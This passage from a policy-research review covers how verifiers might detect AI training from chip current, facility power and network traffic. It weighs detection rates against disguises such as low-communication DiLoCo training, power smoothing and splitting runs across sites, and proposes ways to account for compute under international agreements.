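They also made 680 traces of disguised training, using four disguises that slowed training by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detected the dip of the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The researchers set the rule's threshold to cause no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it caused some on recordings not used to set it.

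The inference traces contain only the kind of work a language model does when it reads a prompt. The model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and then generates the answer token by token, which depends more on memory speed. The 97% therefore doesn't show how well the classifier separates training from the normal mix of work on a chip that serves users.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

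A verifier can also check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, without recognising training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson tests this approach, called a signature check, on one H200. The verifier records the chip's supply current during the declared work, here reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It fits a statistical model to those recordings, then flags anything that differs too much from them. The method needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it.

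The test used 23.4 hours of recordings and one language model with 168 million parameters. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarm while the chip was generating text, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of around six false alarms an hour.

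The check's accuracy depends on the recordings it is built from. With one incomplete set, the monitor raised alarms for nearly all of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would notice the mistake. With another, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. A verifier can guard against this second failure by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it, although training that looks closer to the declared work could still go unnoticed. When the recordings came from a single session, the check flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days.

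An alarm means only that the chip is doing undeclared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during calculations unrelated to AI. Such an alarm is useful under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but an operator with hundreds of changing workloads would have to record all of them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* also shows how poorly a detector can transfer between similar experiments. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published traces and applied them to the new recordings, which came from the same model of chip and the same type of sensor. The classifier whose training data included disguised training labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other classifier mislabelled only 2.4% of these windows, but missed one run of hidden training completely. Rebuilding the classifiers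 may have caused part of the problem, since the new measurement method reached only 91% accuracy on the original traces.

### Finding the rhythm in a building's power

Kimpson and colleagues use the collective signature. Their verifier has one meter on a whole facility's power supply and looks for the cycle of computing and communicating. In a graph of power against frequency, a steady cycle appears as a narrow peak, called a line. They expect the line near 1 Hz because a training step in their model takes about two-thirds of a second to two seconds.

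The line's frequency shifts during a run. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so a hot chip or a congested network link can change the time between steps for seconds or hours. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency then misses the line. Kimpson and colleagues use a tracker based on the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers adapted to follow drifting tones in sonar and astronomers use to search for gravitational waves.

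1. The verifier divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For every frame, it computes the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It gives each frequency a contrast, which is the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power in that frame.
4. It searches for the path through the frames that collects the most contrast, and subtracts one point each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency.
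5. It divides the result by the number of frames and reports training if the score is above a threshold.

The score is therefore

V = (total contrast along the best path − number of moves) / number of frames

Suppose the line is 7.4 times as strong as the median, a contrast of 2, and then shifts to the next frequency. A path that follows it loses one point for the move but gains 2 in every later frame, whereas staying at the old frequency gains roughly nothing. Inference power also varies, but the variation is spread over many frequencies, so no slowly moving path scores highly. In one example inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. The algorithm finds the best of around 10^49 possible paths without trying each one, because at each frame it only needs to keep the best path to each frequency.

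The researchers tested the tracker on simulated power readings from a data centre in which one large job uses 90% of the power for AI work and several small training jobs use the rest. The large job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every large training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of them with the largest drift. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% with no drift, but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracker detected every run.

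The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second removes a 1 Hz cycle, because every reading includes one whole high phase and one whole low phase. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging and to 33% with one reading per second. Two readings a second are enough only because faster rhythms reappear as false slower ones, which the tracker can still find. A meter that filters out those false rhythms needs about 3.4 readings a second.

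These requirements are modest, but existing equipment may not meet them. The built-in meters on Meta's racks average over one second, and Meta logs the result every few seconds, according to Ardestani and colleagues. A verifier would probably have to install its own meters.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise hid 73% of windows, but a verifier who watched for a full day caught 87% of the runs that used it. The full-day test multiplies together the evidence from each window. A window that looks more like training than 99% of inference windows do multiplies the total by 5, while a typical inference window multiplies it by about 0.7. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000. For nearly all of the undetected runs, the evidence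 did not grow on average, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%. Another disguise hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more computation, and the verifier took no more than six hours to catch every run that used it. The extra computation might be different for a model thousands of times larger.

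False alarms are harder to judge, because the 1% rate applies to the researchers' own model of inference, which they have not checked against real measurements. They also simulated five regular loads that did not train a model, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI and inference requests that arrived in a steady rhythm. Three classifiers each labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. Two of them combined the tracker's score with other features of the signal, and the third used the shape of the power trace. The tracker detects a rhythm that training usually produces, so a verifier would need other evidence to establish what caused it.

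### Is "validated on a single cluster" accurate?

The table gives each detection method's tested range, meaning the hardware, scale, layout, training method and operator behaviour under which researchers have tried it. Without these details, a reader might describe training detection as "validated on a single cluster" and conclude that only the step to several sites remains.

| Study | Measurement | Largest scale and layout | Training | Disguises | Main result |
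|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | Eight chips in one machine; nine chip models | Models of up to 70 billion parameters | 20 families, some by attackers who knew the classifier | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One H200 | 17 models, 4 to 21 billion parameters | Four | 97% accuracy on unseen models |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Supply current, compared with declared work | One H200 | One model, 168 million parameters | Five, not adapted to the detector | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
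| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulated data centre | Synchronised steps, 0.5 to 1.5 per second | Eight | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms |

The four studies tested detectors only on single machines or in simulation. The largest real system had eight chips, half as many as the 16 H100s at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration. Applying any of these methods even to a large co-located cluster is therefore an extrapolation.

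Extrapolating per-chip signatures to a large cluster is a fairly short step, because each chip still performs forward passes, backward passes and updates, but the update may look different. A chip that updates all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model moves about 200 GB through its memory, at 14 bytes per weight, which takes an H200 around 40 milliseconds. If a thousand chips share the update of a trillion-parameter model, each handles a billion weights and needs about 3 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule averages the current over 20 milliseconds, so it would blur such a short dip in current. Averaging over a shorter period might recover the dip, and waiting for other chips could make the quiet period longer. None of the four studies measured the net effect.

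The collective signature should become stronger with more chips, but it depends on conditions that had to be assumed in the simulation. The simulated training rhythms were all faster than the 0.4 Hz cycle at the Dominion site. The tracker's search range includes 0.4 Hz, but Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's power management can produce a line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz. Such lines should partly cancel across many chips, but only a measurement at a real site can confirm this. A run with ten-second steps would have its main rhythm at 0.1 Hz, below the search range, so the verifier would have to extend the range and use longer frames.

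Operators also have ordinary reasons to weaken the signal, since large swings in power can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Meta's power-smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it reduced performance by less than 3%. Some utilities now limit power swings. Southern Company, a US utility, allows a facility's power to vary by no more than 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A 10-megawatt swing may still be easy to detect, but smoothing as thorough as Meta's could leave the tracker with no signal to follow, even at a site where nobody is trying to hide anything.

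Simulated data centres in general also warrant caution. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on models that predict how data centres respond to disturbances on the grid. They found no case of a model of a particular facility correctly predicting a measured disturbance that its makers had not used to build it. Those models serve a different purpose from the training simulation, but they must represent much of the same equipment between the chips and the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam also warn that evidence from one measuring point, such as a rack, does not establish what a meter at another point would record.

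Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment. Until someone takes such measurements, claims that distributed training can be detected from a facility's power draw depend on two untested extrapolations, from simulation to a real cluster and from one cluster to several sites.

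## What happens to each signature when training is spread out

Spreading out a training run affects the signatures differently because they depend on different parts of the process. Islands send less data when they synchronise less often. The rhythm in a building's power draw depends on whether the chips behind its meter still compute and wait at the same time. Every chip still has to calculate gradients and update weights, no matter how far apart the chips are. Researchers have measured some of these effects on real hardware, but others are only inferred from simulations or from how training works, and a few are still unknown.

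### Traffic between groups of chips

An interconnect limit caps the data that groups of chips can send each other at a level that makes large-scale training impractical but still allows inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a simple version and tested it against DiLoCo. They used two machines with two A100s each, and software that reported the traffic between the machines every 15 seconds. Sustained traffic above 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) set off an alarm.

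The ordinary training runs fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The Llama model was then trained again with DiLoCo, set to synchronise every 500 steps.

| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s, continuous |
| DiLoCo | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with almost nothing in between |
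| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |

DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of traffic still triggered the alarm. They were at least 150 times the alarm level and 15,000 times the traffic of text inference.

This measurement is evidence against claims in two reviews of AI governance. *Beyond Training* (2026) asserts that low-communication training can give each machine a pattern of computation and traffic indistinguishable from non-AI work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites INTELLECT-1, which synchronised every 38 minutes, as an example of how a training run's signature can be disguised. But infrequent exchanges can still be large. Even at one byte per weight, sending INTELLECT-1's 10 billion weights every 38 minutes would average about 4.4 MB/s, more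 than four times the alarm level.

The experiment was small, however. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not say how long the DiLoCo run lasted, but 100 GB is enough for only about three to six exchanges of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two to four bytes per weight. They tested only a basic form of DiLoCo, with models that fit on one or two chips. They say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less confident in the details.

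They also call their software "trivially spoofable", because it runs on the operator's machines and the operator could change its reports. The software covered only the main network connection and the links inside each machine, so it would have missed traffic on any other network. They mention that Amodo Design has prototyped a limit that runs on separate network processors, which could reduce reliance on the operator's software.

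Permitted work can also cause false alarms. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the alarm level even when the operator ran only inference. Image generation came close to that level and might have exceeded it with twice as many requests. A verifier could allow occasional model loads and set a higher alarm level for image services, but that would leave a smaller gap between permitted work and training.

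### Why the margin may narrow

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They assume that a training step takes ten seconds and that one gradient is about 1.34 terabytes. For inference, they assume that each chip processes up to about 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. Their estimate covers only ordinary training, but we can use the same assumptions to estimate traffic for low-communication training and for inference at a larger site.

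| Work | Average traffic out of the group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 134 GB/s |
| Synchronising every 500 steps | 270 MB/s |
| Synchronising every 500 steps, with 4-bit numbers | 67 MB/s |
| Inference on 72 chips | 1.4 MB/s |
| Inference on 3,600 chips | 72 MB/s |

For a group of 72 chips, ordinary training produces over 90,000 times as much traffic as inference. Synchronising every 500 steps reduces the ratio to about 190, and also sending 4-bit numbers reduces it to about 47. The ratio is still large, but it is about 2,000 times smaller than for ordinary training.

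The margin also depends on how many chips are behind the measured cable. An island sends one set of weight differences per exchange whether it has 72 chips or 3,600, but inference traffic grows with the number of chips because more chips can serve more users. With 3,600 chips, the inference traffic in the table slightly exceeds that of the compressed training run. A limit between small groups of chips should therefore work better than a meter on the external connection of a large site. This conclusion follows from rough assumptions, and real inference traffic per chip may be much lower.

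Larger models do not automatically reduce training traffic. If an island of a given speed processes the same number of tokens per step, doubling the size of a dense model doubles both the data in each exchange and the time between exchanges. The average stays the same:

average traffic = (bytes per weight × FLOP per second) / (6 × steps between exchanges × tokens per step)

The number of weights cancels out, but larger models still make the limit harder to set because many of them do not fit on one machine. During inference, the machines that share such a model must exchange intermediate results for every token, so the verifier has to allow fast connections among all of them. More training can then take place inside the permitted group without crossing the limit. The experiment did not test this kind of inference.

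If the islands exchange the model in parts, the peaks in traffic shrink but the total stays the same. This gives a burst alarm less to detect but doesn't affect an alarm that counts bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use both kinds. Their byte-count alarm goes off after 2 GB in an hour, which the compressed DeepSeek-sized run would send in about 30 seconds. They consider volume the more reliable measure, partly because readings 15 seconds apart can miss short events. Compression reduces the volume, however, so it narrows the margin for both alarms.

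A hard bandwidth cap would work better than an alarm. At 1 MB/s, one compressed exchange of the DeepSeek-sized model would take almost four days, enough time for more than 30,000 ten-second training steps. The original DiLoCo experiments showed a small loss of quality with 1,000 steps between exchanges, and there is no comparable evidence that an operator could wait 30,000 steps and still merge the islands successfully.

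### Facility power when the sites stay in step

Spreading training across distant sites should not by itself remove the power rhythm. If twenty sites average their gradients at every step, each site still alternates between computing and waiting. Each site's power swing is about a twentieth of the total, but so is its load, so the swing is just as prominent on the site's own meter. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* found in simulations that dispersing AI sites could even intensify some oscillations in the power grid, which would not happen if distance removed the rhythm.

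However, long connections may slow the rhythm. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds for a training step, or 1 to 0.1 Hz. If a step takes one second of computation and the exchange between sites adds three seconds of waiting, the rhythm falls to 0.25 Hz, just below the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched.

Measurements on small clusters support the idea that the power swings of synchronised chips add up. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) recorded closely aligned power draws on chips that were training copies of the same model. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) used up to 16 servers with four H100s each and found that the standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, both when fine-tuning a language model and when training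 an image generator. The standard deviation also includes slower changes, such as pauses to evaluate the model, so it does not isolate the power swings from the training steps.

### Islands behind one meter

When low-communication training runs in one building, the chips within each island still synchronise at every step, so each island has a strong rhythm of its own. The islands do not wait for one another between merges, so their rhythms can drift apart.

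Suppose that M islands have power swings of the same size, A, and the same frequency. Island i has phase φᵢ, which gives its position in the cycle. The combined swing R is then

R² = A² × (M + 2 × the sum of cos(φᵢ − φⱼ) over all pairs of islands)

If the islands are in step, the cosine for each of the M × (M − 1) / 2 pairs is 1, so R = M × A. If their phases are independent, the cosines average zero and R is typically about √M × A. For example, eight islands that each swing by 1 megawatt produce a combined swing of 8 megawatts when they are in step, but typically about 2.8 megawatts when their phases are independent. The building's average power is the same in both cases.

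Whether a detector would miss the weaker swing depends on what else the meter records. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues tested compares the power of the line with the typical power at other frequencies, on a logarithmic scale. Eight independent islands reduce the line to an eighth of its former power, which lowers its contrast by ln 8, or about 2.1, if the background stays the same. A line that was originally 7.4 times as strong as the background would then fall just below it. But random variation in the islands' steps also produces some of the background, and this part shrinks in the same proportion as the line. The contrast may therefore change little if the islands use nearly all of the building's electricity, and much more if a large inference service shares the meter.

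Kimpson and colleagues exclude runs that abandon synchronous steps, so their main detection rates do not apply to islands. Two of their simulations are closer to this case, though neither included islands that train separately and then merge. In the first, they reduced the main training run's share of the power for AI work from 90% to as little as 20%, and gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs with their own rhythms. The tracker still detected every run, which suggests that several independent rhythms don't necessarily hide each other. In the second, they simulated a single "asynchronous" run whose steps drifted and slipped in time. Three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings.

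The assumption of independent phases is also uncertain. In plain DiLoCo, the islands restart together after every merge. In the power model of Kimpson and colleagues, step length varies at random by about 10%. The timing error after n steps is then about 0.1 × √n steps, so the islands would lose alignment within the first few dozen steps of a 500-step round. With 1% variation, the error would be only about a fifth of a step by the end of the round, and the islands could remain partly aligned throughout. A steady difference in speed between islands would misalign them sooner. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the islands do not restart together at all.

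Research on unrelated jobs in one data centre gives some idea of what a meter might record. In *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026) simulated training and fine-tuning jobs behind a common meter. Starting jobs at random times, rather than as early as possible, reduced the mean-square variation in power between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 67%. The swings were about 43% smaller, but a peak near 1 Hz remained.

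The building's power controls may also affect the alignment. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) models jobs that share a power cap, which slows the chips when total demand is high, so each job's speed depends on the others. Controls that respond quickly push the power peaks apart, while a delay of more than half a training step can synchronize the jobs and restore the full power swing. Very similar jobs can also form groups that peak in turn, which would produce a line at a multiple of the step frequency. With one-second steps, two groups would produce a line at 2 Hz, above the tracker's search range. Islands from the same run are likely to be very similar, so they could form groups in this way. The paper's analysis uses theory and simulation, with no measurements from a real facility.

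A verifier could avoid much of this uncertainty by metering each island's power supply separately, if the building's wiring allows it. When every site contains exactly one island, each site's meter records a complete, synchronised rhythm. Low-communication training over several sites could therefore be easier to detect from power readings than the same islands in one building.

The merges may add a slower pattern. *PowerScale* (2026) describes how sites that train together waste energy when the faster ones wait idle for the slowest. With two-second steps and a merge every 500 steps, this idling could cause a dip in power about every 17 minutes. A verifier would need hours of recordings to recognise the pattern, and nobody appears to have tested it as a detection signature. Versions of DiLoCo in which islands do not wait would produce little or no dip.

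### Signals from individual chips

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges between islands, but not the number of optimiser updates. Each of the 500 inner steps still has a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update, so a sensor on one chip should record much the same sequence as in ordinary training.

The update may even become easier to detect. When a thousand chips share the update of a trillion-parameter model, each chip takes about 3 milliseconds to do its part. If the operator divides the chips into four islands, each island updates its own full copy of the model. Each chip then handles four times as many weights, and the quiet period in its current lasts about 12 milliseconds. This is closer to the 20 milliseconds over which Gargiulo and Kulp average the current, although a verifier might still need a shorter averaging window.

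Recordings of training must be long enough to include an update. Gargiulo and Kulp designed their experiment so that every five-second recording contained at least one complete update. If each step took ten seconds, some five-second recordings would contain none. The same problem arises in any large run with long steps, whether or not it uses DiLoCo.

Detectors that use a chip's own readings may be more affected by the change in communication, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relied partly on data exchanged between chips. That exchange would continue inside an island and become rare only between islands. The classifier did catch training disguised by exchanging gradients less often, but this result does not transfer directly to DiLoCo. The disguised training accumulated gradients over several batches before each update, while DiLoCo keeps updating the weights between exchanges.

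No one seems to have published a test of a per-chip detector on DiLoCo. Rahman and Tajdari list neither DiLoCo nor reinforcement learning among their workloads. They expected training to stay distinctive in larger clusters because it communicates heavily, and low-communication training weakens that reason, though not the argument from optimiser updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran DiLoCo on real chips but recorded only data traffic. A similar experiment with current sensors and chip readings would need very little hardware.

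### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make the signatures less distinct even when all the chips are in one building, because most of the work is inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating answers took 87% of the energy in the post-training stages specific to that model. They describe this generation as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

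A per-chip detector would probably classify the chips that generate answers as running inference, which is correct but misses that the inference is part of training. To detect the training, the verifier would have to find the chips that update the weights. In the Olmo 3 run, these drew only 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 watts for the generating chips, because they spent around 75% of their time waiting for answers. A verifier who looked for high average power would therefore pick the wrong chips. The update should still cause a dip in current, but a short recording could easily miss it by falling within a waiting period.

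How much this problem matters depends on how much of the training is reinforcement learning. The final post-training runs specific to the Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 97,000 chip-hours, while training the base model it shares with other versions took about 1.1 million. A verifier who missed the reinforcement learning could still have detected the earlier training. But if the operator started from a model that somebody else had already trained, there would be no earlier stage to detect.

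The operator can divide the chips between generation and training in several ways, even in one building. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, describe three arrangements:

- **Taking turns:** The same chips generate answers and then train on them. Their power changes as they switch between the two kinds of work.
- **Separate pools in step:** One group of chips generates while another trains. Each group waits for the other, and the new weights pass to the generating chips after every update.
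- **Asynchronous pools:** Both groups work at once. The generating chips use slightly old weights, and the two groups do not have to pause at the same points.

The cycle of generation and training is also slower than the one researchers look for in facility meter readings. Olmo 3 generated answers averaging over 10,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds, so the cycle would repeat at 0.005 Hz or slower if the chips alternated between generation and training. Kimpson and colleagues searched only down to 0.3 Hz. A training phase might contain several steps at the usual, faster rhythm, but these would occupy only part of the cycle. With asynchronous pools, the total power may not have a clear cycle.

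An operator might change the power pattern for ordinary reasons, such as saving energy. Sharma and colleagues also tested lower clock speeds for generation and training, and saved up to 28% of the chips' energy per training token with little loss of speed. They then built a controller that adjusts the clock speeds during the run. A verifier who compares the electrical current with earlier recordings of declared work would have to allow for such changes.

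Network traffic could increase or decrease. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 20 kilobytes at two bytes per token, but the updated weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending those weights every 200 seconds would average 320 MB/s, which would far exceed the 1 MB/s alarm level if the traffic crosses a monitored link. This traffic goes mainly in one direction and resembles the loading of a model for inference, so a verifier who permits model loads would also need to limit how often they occur. If the same machines generate answers and train, much less of this traffic may cross the link.

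Reinforcement learning could also split the signatures between sites. An operator could update the weights at one site and generate answers at several others, which would not need to exchange gradients with one another. At those other sites, the verifier would record inference and regular deliveries of new weights.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning and LoRA as open problems for interconnect limits. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so it has much less to synchronise. Morrison and colleagues measured energy but not network traffic, so their results do not settle what reinforcement learning would look like in interconnect monitoring.

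### Signatures by training layout

The table separates measurements from derivations and unknowns. "Measured" applies only to the hardware researchers recorded on, so the result may not hold at frontier scale.

| Training layout | Traffic between groups of chips | Rhythm in facility power | Signals from individual chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training at one site | **Measured:** 2 to 3 GB/s between two machines | **Measured:** the rhythm exists at a 100-megawatt site. **Derived:** detection rates come from simulations | **Measured:** detectable on single machines with up to eight chips |
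| Several sites that synchronise at every step | **Derived:** heavy traffic between sites | **Derived:** each site keeps its rhythm, possibly at a lower frequency | **Derived:** little change |
| Several islands in one building | **Measured:** DiLoCo bursts caught on four A100s. **Unknown:** large models and smoother sending | **Derived:** the combined swing falls from M × A towards √M × A. **Unknown:** detection rate | **Derived:** optimiser updates remain. **Unknown:** detection rate |
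| One island at each site | **Derived:** less traffic, which may overlap with inference at a large site | **Derived:** each site keeps the full rhythm of its island | **Derived:** optimiser updates remain. **Unknown:** detection rate |
| Reinforcement learning | **Derived:** frequent transfers of weights if generation and training use separate machines. **Unknown:** actual traffic | **Derived:** a much slower cycle, or none when the pools are asynchronous. **Unknown:** detection rate | **Measured:** most energy goes to inference, and training chips are often idle. **Unknown:** detection rate |

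## Measuring one training run across many sites

Even a detector that worked perfectly in every layout would show only that a site is training, not how much computation the whole run has used.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s and divides them among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds. The totals are then

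One site: 5,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP

Whole run: 20 × (1.56 × 10^25) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Each site uses less compute than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law, but the whole run uses three times that much. If twenty unrelated companies each trained a separate model at these sites, power meters and chip sensors would record much the same thing, but no model would cross the threshold. To distinguish the two cases, the verifier has to show that at least seven of the sites are working on one model.

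A lower threshold makes this easier. Each site alone passes the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so proof that one of them trained a single model for 90 days would be enough. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each site would violate the limit within six days. An operator could respond by using many smaller sites, and the verifier's main difficulty would then be finding them.

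Stricter limits on each site do not fully solve the problem either. Baker and colleagues point out that small violations in different places can add up to a large one. They suggest a buffer, such as setting each part's limit at half the overall limit. With 20 sites, each site's limit would have to be a twentieth of the overall limit. A verifier who doesn't know the number of sites cannot choose a safe limit.

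Legal definitions can at least apply to the total across all sites. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the research institute behind the draft, concedes that this definition is hard to enforce. An operator caught with one small group of chips could deny that the group was part of a larger cluster.

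### Compute structuring

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues warn that cloud customers could split training runs to avoid attention, much as people sometimes break up large bank transactions to avoid reporting requirements, which bank regulators call structuring. They expect a provider to recognise a run split among its own data centres fairly easily, because it has all the records. If the customer uses several providers, each has only some of the records, and they would have to share commercially sensitive information, which may raise competition-law problems.

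Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to link the parts of a training run that a customer has split up. The method covers both training in stages, where the customer passes partially trained weights from one job to the next, and training at several sites at once.

1. Each provider flags any job that exceeds a set level of total computation, speed or data exchange between machines. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, the level for total computation could be 10^24.
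2. For each customer, the verifier adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another.
3. The verifier also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If a combined total or speed is too high, the verifier inspects the jobs.

All 20 sites in the example would be flagged at the first step. Whether the verifier then adds them together depends on the data threshold chosen in step 3. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the size of the model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude.

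That choice matters a great deal for low-communication training. Over 90 days, ordinary training of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight and ten seconds per step, would send about 1.6 million terabytes (TB) from each site. Synchronising every 500 steps with 4-bit numbers would cut this by a factor of 2,000, to about 780 TB. If the level were set 1,000 times below ordinary traffic, at about 1,600 TB, the verifier would treat the sites as unrelated. It would catch the run if the level were 10,000 times below, at about 160 TB.

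Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the parts exchange almost nothing, as when an operator could train sections of a model independently and combine them at the end. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training, and that these companies know who their customers are and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. An operator who owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report its jobs.

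The method also needs each provider to recognise training on its own chips. Rahman and Tajdari warn that this defence against structuring fails if customers can pass training off as other work. Measuring a distributed run therefore requires good detection at each site, though that alone is not enough.

### Evidence that could connect the sites

Power and current readings say little about whether two sites share a model, so a verifier needs other evidence.

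| Evidence | What it can establish | What it assumes | Does it work on installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run records | Which sites took part and how much each computed | The operator declares every site and job | Yes |
| Recomputation | Whether the declared work produced the recorded results | Complete records and a computer both sides trust | Yes, with added equipment |
| Traffic between sites | Which sites exchange enough data to share a run | The verifier knows the sites and can monitor their external links | Yes |
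| Chip registry | How many chips each owner has and where they should be | Nearly all chips are on it, including those sold years ago | Yes, but older chips are harder to trace |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is where its owner says it is | The chip is switched on and online, and its secret key is secure | Only on some recent chips |
| Financial records | Who bought or rented large amounts of computation | Sellers and cloud companies keep honest records and share them | Yes |
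| Whistleblowers | Potentially anything, including the purpose of a site | Insiders understand what they see and can report it safely | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | What is at one address on one day | The verifier has a right to enter and knows where to go | Yes |

Records are the simplest evidence if the operator is honest, because a complete record of the run would list all 20 sites. A dishonest operator might declare 20 separate runs instead. Recomputation could expose this if the sites use DiLoCo. Between merges, a site's weights change only because of its own data, so a trusted machine can reproduce the change. At each merge, the weights also shift because of training at the other 19 sites, and that shift cannot be reproduced from the site's own data.

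If the verifier reran random 10-step stretches of a run that merges every 500 steps, about 2% of the stretches would include a merge, so a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. With Decoupled DiLoCo, which merges some part of the model at almost every step, nearly every stretch would include a merge. These estimates follow from how the training methods work, but nobody appears to have tried this kind of check. It would also require a good deal of new infrastructure. The scheme that Harack and colleagues describe needs verification hardware in every data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust with private data.

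Network traffic could show which sites are part of the same training run, but at sites this large, its volume may not distinguish training with compressed updates from inference. Its destinations are more informative, because an inference service mostly sends data to its users, while sites training a model together have to share updates with each other, directly or through a central server.

Random sampling of chips can also work across many sites. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit describes a system in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of their work and the verifier examines a random selection of chips. He proves that an operator cannot reduce the chance of detection by using more chips for less time each, even though many of those chips would then never save a snapshot of the forbidden run.

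A simple model shows why. Suppose that n of the C chips in the country work on the run for a time t, and that chips save snapshots at random moments at an average rate f. The chance that a randomly selected chip has a snapshot of the run is

(n / C) × (1 − e^(−f × t))

With a million chips in total and one snapshot a month, a run that uses 100,000 chips for three months gives a 9.5% chance for each chip selected. If the operator does the same work in one month on 300,000 chips, the chance doubles to 19%. The number of sites does not affect this calculation. However, the verifier can only select chips it knows about, and the chips need firmware that saves snapshots and that the operator cannot alter.

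### Accounting for chip time

A verifier may not need to connect the sites. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which an operator shows what its chips were doing until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At the speed assumed above, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A company with a million H100s has 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, so it would have to account for about 97% of them to rule out a run of that size. The limit would hold whether the unexplained 3% was at one site or spread over a hundred.

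This approach suits distributed training well, but it requires accurate measurement. Lucid Computing aims to estimate computation from power with a 10% error, which would leave three times as much uncertainty as the example allows. Compute accounting also covers only the chips on the verifier's list.

For rented chips, billing records could provide a rougher count. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits in which cloud companies estimate each customer's total from four figures:

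computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

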